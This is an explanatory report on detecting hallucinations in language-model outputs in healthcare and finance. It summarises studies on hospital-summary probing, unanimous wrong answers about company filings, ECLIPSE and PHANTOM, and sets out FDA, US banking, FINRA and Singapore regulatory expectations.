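Wienholt and colleagues suggest building the detector into the software that radiologists already use, where it could withhold an unstable answer or show its score. They estimate that it would cost $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing the answers, and add about six seconds if the calls run in parallel. They describe the work as a proof of concept and say a radiologist should verify outputs in safety-critical use. It is also unknown whether radiologists would trust the remaining answers too much once the system withheld the unstable ones.

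### Summarising records

When a patient leaves hospital, a model can turn the clinical notes into a summary with instructions. The notes are in the prompt, so the main risk is a statement they don't support, such as a drug the patient was never prescribed.

Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, try to find the exact words that lack support. Their method reads a finished summary twice, once with the hospital notes in the prompt and once without. One of its signals is the change in the probability of each token t:

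$$\log P(t \mid \text{notes, earlier text}) - \log P(t \mid \text{earlier text})$$

If the notes mention metoprolol, the model should give that word a much higher probability in the summary when it has the notes than when it doesn't. If the probability barely changes, the word may have come from the model's training rather than the notes. The method combines hundreds of such signals, including some from attention and hidden states, in a classifier trained on words that medical experts had marked as unsupported.

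The researchers used 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 generated by language models. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for two of the six models they used to read the summaries. Flagging words at random would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the generated ones.

| Model reading the summary | Doctors' summaries: best other method | Doctors' summaries: Reverse Probing | Generated summaries: best other method | Generated summaries: Reverse Probing |
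|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The improvement is much smaller on generated summaries, which a hospital would need to check, and it almost disappears with the larger model. Most of the eight competing methods also had no expert labels to learn from, and the researchers had to adapt these methods to text that the model hadn't written.

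An "unsupported" statement in a doctor's summary may still be true, since the doctor may have known something that the notes left out. All the notes come from one medical centre, and each test set contained only about 20 summaries. The method processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes, while semantic entropy took seven to eight hours.

### Trials with patients

A study of how these detectors affect care would have to measure whether clinicians act on the flags and whether patients do better. Such studies are rare for medical language models in general. *Accountability for large language models in health care* cites a review of 4,609 clinical studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The article calls it unsafe to assume that human oversight can make up for the missing evidence.

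### What regulators require

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies the law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists conditions for the exemption, two of which are directly relevant to confidence scores. The software must give its recommendations to a healthcare professional, and it must let that person independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

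These conditions don't require a numerical confidence score, and adding one probably wouldn't satisfy them, because a score doesn't explain a recommendation. Showing what remains uncertain might help, since under the guidance, as National Law Review summarises it, software should present relevant patient information and other "knowns" and "unknowns". Chatbots that advise patients directly and software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption.

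According to another article in National Law Review, the FDA considers how little time the clinician has and how automated the software is when it decides whether independent review is realistic. A detector that releases high-scoring answers without review could therefore make it harder to qualify for the exemption.

Boie and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Low scores could help reviewers decide which answers to examine first, but in the Kenyan clinics some harmful advice reached the final notes even though a clinician was responsible for them.

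## Where would these detectors be used in finance, and how well do they work there?

Financial firms could use closed-book detectors wherever a language model reads documents, does calculations or answers customers. Researchers have tested detectors on stored questions about company filings. For other tasks, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) proposes several methods but gives no measured results. Pesaranghader and Li work at the Canadian bank CIBC but don't report that it uses such a detector with customers.

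| Use | What a low score would trigger | What a missed error could do | Is the source in the prompt? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company filings | A check of the figures | Put a wrong growth rate into an investment decision | Yes | Tested on stored questions |
| Analyst research | A check of the doubtful claims | Mislead investors who rely on a report | Partly | Proposed, with tests only of single calculations |
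| Customer service and advice | A search, or a transfer to a person | Misstate what an insurance policy covers | Sometimes | Proposed |
| Compliance work | Review by a specialist | Apply a rule wrongly | Usually | Proposed |
| Extracting data from contracts | A manual check of one field | Enter a wrong date or sum in a bank's records | Yes | Proposed |

For customer service, Pesaranghader and Li suggest asking the model for its confidence and searching for evidence before the customer sees a doubtful answer. In their example, the model gives a confidence of 0.65 that the Bank of Canada intends to raise interest rates. The example also shows a problem for analyst research, where a low score on a forecast may only mean that the future is uncertain.

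In compliance work, the reason for a decision matters as well as the decision. Pesaranghader and Li describe a method called RACE, which samples several answers together with their reasoning. It adds the uncertainty of the reasoning to that of the answer and subtracts their overlap:

$$\text{total uncertainty} = U_{\text{reasoning}} + U_{\text{answer}} - \text{overlap}$$

Each U is an entropy, and the overlap measures how much the reasoning and the answer vary together. Suppose a model rejects a mortgage application in all four samples, but cites the correct affordability limit of 0.6 in two and a wrong limit of 0.7 in the other two. The answers agree, so their uncertainty and the overlap are 0, but the uncertainty of the reasoning is log 2, or 0.69. If the model cited 0.7 every time, the total would be 0 and the method would miss the mistake.

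### Why the filing has to be in the prompt

Share prices change constantly and companies publish new accounts every quarter, so what a model learned about them in training is soon out of date. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25% when the latest figure is 5.00%. The model may repeat the old figure confidently, just as it may name a chief executive who has since been replaced.

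If a model gives a company's quarterly profit as $3.7 billion under one wording of a question and $4.1 billion under another, someone still has to look up the correct figure.

Tests in finance usually put the company's filing in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember the figures. It can still read the wrong row or miscalculate. The detector scores the answer without looking anything up, so it can't detect that the filing is out of date.

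### How often are unanimous answers wrong?

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer about a filing. Each question comes with an excerpt containing text and a table. Working step by step, the model must find one to three numbers and use them to calculate a change, a ratio or a share.

About 6,100 questions come from FinQA, which financial analysts wrote about large US companies' filings from 1999 to 2019. Another 1,138 come from TAT-QA, which has shorter questions about tables in annual reports. Wang tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, and Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode switched off.

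A program grades the answers. It accepts an answer p if it is within 2% of the reference g on at least one of five scales:

$$\min_{s \in S} \frac{|ps-g|}{|g|} \le 0.02, \qquad S = \{1,\ 100,\ 0.01,\ 1000,\ 0.001\}$$

A small constant prevents division by zero. An answer of 12.5 matches a reference of 0.125, since both can mean 12.5%, but −12.5 doesn't. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the resulting labels are wrong.

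To measure confidence, Wang sampled eight more answers at a temperature of 0.7 and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. The last column of this table, for FinQA, follows from Wang's counts:

| Model | Correct overall | Answers that were unanimous | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Errors that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% | 62% |
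| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1% | 72% | 20% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% | 13% |

Qwen, the most accurate model, also made the most unanimous errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked. A detector that flagged every disagreement among a model's answers would miss 62% of Qwen's mistakes and 13% of Llama's. On TAT-QA, between 4% and 7% of all answers were unanimous and wrong.

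### Can a probe detect the unanimous errors?

Wang compared an activation probe with four output scores: three based on token probabilities, and P(True). The probe is a logistic regression on hidden states from two thirds of the way through the model, averaged over the answer's tokens. Wang kept all the questions about a document together when splitting the data, so no probe was tested on a document it was trained on. Splitting the questions at random had raised AUROC by up to 0.03.

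This table gives AUROC for unanimous answers only. The "combined" column shows results for a classifier trained on all four output scores, and the "before answering" column shows results for a probe that reads the model's state just before it starts to write.

| Dataset and model | Best output score | Output scores combined | Probe before answering | Probe of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3 8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
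| FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3 8B | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

On FinQA, the probe clearly beat both the best output score and the trained combination. The combination learned from the same labelled answers, so access to labels doesn't explain the probe's lead. The TAT-QA results are much less certain because each model gave only 44 to 74 unanimous wrong answers. For Qwen and Llama, the probe's lead over the best single score could be due to chance.

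The probe's advantage is smaller when the test includes answers that vary. Over all FinQA answers, the probe scored 0.76 to 0.79. Agreement among the eight samples scored higher for Llama, 0.82 compared with 0.76, but it requires eight extra answers per question.

### What does the probe detect?

Part of the probe's success comes from surface features of the text. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random weights, and it still reached an AUROC of about 0.63. Probes on the trained models' initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 0.67 to 0.70 on FinQA. These controls cover all answers, while the table covers only unanimous ones, so they aren't exact baselines for it. But they suggest that a probe score of 0.70 shows much less about the model's knowledge than its margin over chance (0.5) would imply.

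On FinQA, the probe that reads the model's internal state before it answers did nearly as well as the one that also reads the answer. For Llama, adding the answer made almost no difference. Much of the signal must therefore come from the question and the filing, and the probe may mainly learn which questions the model tends to get wrong.

The probe also doesn't transfer well between datasets. Training it on one dataset and testing it on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below the AUROC of the output scores on the test dataset. Both datasets contain numerical questions about company filings, so a bank would probably need new graded answers even for a closely related task.

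Wang also sorted the unanimous FinQA errors by type. These are the ranges across the models, with AUROC for separating each type from unanimous correct answers:

| Type of error | Share of unanimous errors | Output scores combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right figures, wrong calculation | 38–53% | 0.50–0.56 | 0.70–0.74 |
| A needed figure missing from the working | 27–38% | 0.57–0.69 | 0.66–0.76 |
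| Wrong sign | 11–12% | 0.47–0.61 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Wrong scale | 3–4% | 0.68–0.73 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Model declined to answer | 4–10% | 0.84–0.96 | 0.83–0.98 |

(The AUROCs in the last two rows exclude Llama, which made too few of these errors.) The probe helps most with wrong calculations and wrong signs, such as reporting a loss as a profit. Refusals are easy to detect with either method, and removing them hardly changed the probe's lead.

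### Choosing which answers to review

If a firm can review only a fifth of the answers, it can start with those that have the lowest scores. This table shows the share of all FinQA errors that reviewers would find, assuming they recognise every error they see:

| Model | Random choice | P(True) | Output scores combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 32% | 38% | 44% |
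| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 38% | 38% |

Qwen gets about 300 of every 1,000 answers wrong. Reviewing 200 answers chosen by the probe would find about 135 of these errors, leaving about 165 in the other 800 answers, or one in five. Choosing answers this way makes better use of reviewers' time, but the unreviewed answers are still not safe to use without checking.

The difference is larger for unanimous errors. With the same review capacity, the probe found 40% of Qwen's and 26% of Llama's, while P(True) found 23% and 7%.

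A firm can use this method only if it runs the model itself. Wang's results also don't cover larger models, built-in reasoning modes or written answers, so we can infer little from them about how well a probe would work on an analyst's report.

### ECLIPSE and the supplied evidence

ECLIPSE, a detector from Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, measures whether a supplied passage makes an answer more likely. For an answer A, a question Q and a passage E, its central measure is:

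$$\Delta L = \log P(A \mid Q,E) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

Suppose a passage gives a company's revenue as $81.8 billion. The model might assign that answer a probability of 0.01 without the passage and 0.60 with it, so ΔL, the change in log probability, is log 60, or 4.1. The probability of a false answer, $94.2 billion, might fall from 0.01 to 0.001, for a ΔL of −2.3. Reverse Probing makes the same comparison for hospital summaries. ECLIPSE combines ΔL with semantic entropy from ten sampled answers and several other measures in a classifier trained on labelled answers.

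This makes ECLIPSE a borderline case of closed-book detection. It doesn't search for anything, because the passage is already in the prompt. But it extracts facts from the answer and lowers one of its measures if they contradict the passage, which is similar to what a retrieval-based fact checker does after its search.

Singha tested ECLIPSE on 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls. Each question had a correct answer and a false version of it, made by changing a number, swapping a name, reversing a claim or adding an invented fact. ECLIPSE, using GPT-3.5's token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.89 on these 200 answers, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy.

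The paper's title claims a 92% cut in the hallucination rate. This figure comes from accepting only the 60 answers that each method trusted most. About 2 of these were false with ECLIPSE and 26 with semantic entropy, or 3.3% and 43.3%. With 2 errors in 60 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 11.5%. When each method accepted 180 answers, the rates were 44.4% and 51.1%, a reduction of only 13%. (ECLIPSE couldn't have done better there, since rejecting 20 answers leaves at least 80 of the 100 false ones.)

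Semantic entropy was also a very weak baseline for this test. It measures the spread in meaning among newly sampled answers, and the correct and false versions of an answer share a question and a passage. The expected spread is therefore the same for both and can't be used to identify the false one.

A more serious problem is that GPT-3.5 didn't make these errors itself. A model that misreads a passage may well give the wrong figure a high probability when that passage is in the prompt, and ΔL could then look much as it does for a correct answer. Singha acknowledges that real hallucinations may differ from the altered answers, and that the contradiction check may inflate the results because it closely matches how some of the false answers were made.

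The test therefore shows that ECLIPSE can often recognise an answer that someone has altered to conflict with a passage, but not how much it would reduce a financial chatbot's errors.

ECLIPSE also depends on token probabilities. Claude 3 Haiku didn't provide them, so Singha substituted rough estimates, and the AUROC fell to 0.59. The change of model may explain some of that drop.

### Types of error in long filings

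*Beyond Binary Detection*, a November study by Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), examines which kinds of false answer a detector misses. The detector is a language model that judges each answer against the filing and the correct answer, so it isn't closed-book, and a firm couldn't use it on questions whose answers the firm doesn't know. But the results show that a detector's overall accuracy can hide how often it misses particular kinds of false answer.

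The researchers used 454 questions from PHANTOM, a benchmark based on US company filings, with excerpts of up to 30,000 tokens. A language model wrote nine kinds of false answer to each question, and a second check confirmed which were really false. These are the miss rates of the original detector for seven of the nine kinds:

| Kind of false answer | Missed |
|---|---|
| Regulatory error | 5.3% |
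| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong name | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| General false answer in PHANTOM's style | 46.8% |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the same detector 100% accuracy on wrong dates and periods, which conflicts with the miss rate above.)

The length of the filing made no clear difference. For most kinds of error, the detector was more likely to miss answers that differed greatly from the correct one than answers with a small change. A firm that tests a detector only by altering figures could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

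The original detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%. Calling every answer false would have scored 89%, because 3,654 of the 4,085 test answers were false. A revised prompt, which has the detector decide whether an answer is false before identifying the kind of error, raised accuracy to 95.6%.

A detector could also do well on PHANTOM's own answers just by flagging long ones, because the false answers average 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0.

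### What supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies revised their guidance on models in April 2026, but a footnote excludes generative AI, including language models, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". For other models, the revised *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks generally validate a model before first use, compare its output with real outcomes and monitor it as products, clients or data change. Under the guidance, banks should choose suitable controls for generative AI through their own risk management.

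The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026), the agencies also plan to request information about generative AI.

The guidance does cover traditional statistical models and non-generative AI. An activation probe is usually a logistic regression, so a bank may have to treat the probe as a model under the guidance even though the language model it monitors is exempt. To validate the probe, the bank would compare its scores with graded answers, and Wang's transfer results show why it would need to repeat this for each new task.

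FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, added a section on generative AI to its 2026 annual oversight report. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the report suggests that firms test these tools for accuracy and reliability, then monitor them with output logs and records of the model in use. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, adds that a chatbot's messages may count as regulated communications, which firms must review and keep. A firm could use a confidence score to decide which messages to review first, but the score probably wouldn't replace these duties.

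Singapore's guidelines explicitly cover language models. The country's central bank issued them on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, to all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. The requirements on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle follow a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may adjust their approach to their level of risk.

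Under these guidelines, institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). That includes closed models, where a bank usually can't read the activations and may not receive the token probabilities.
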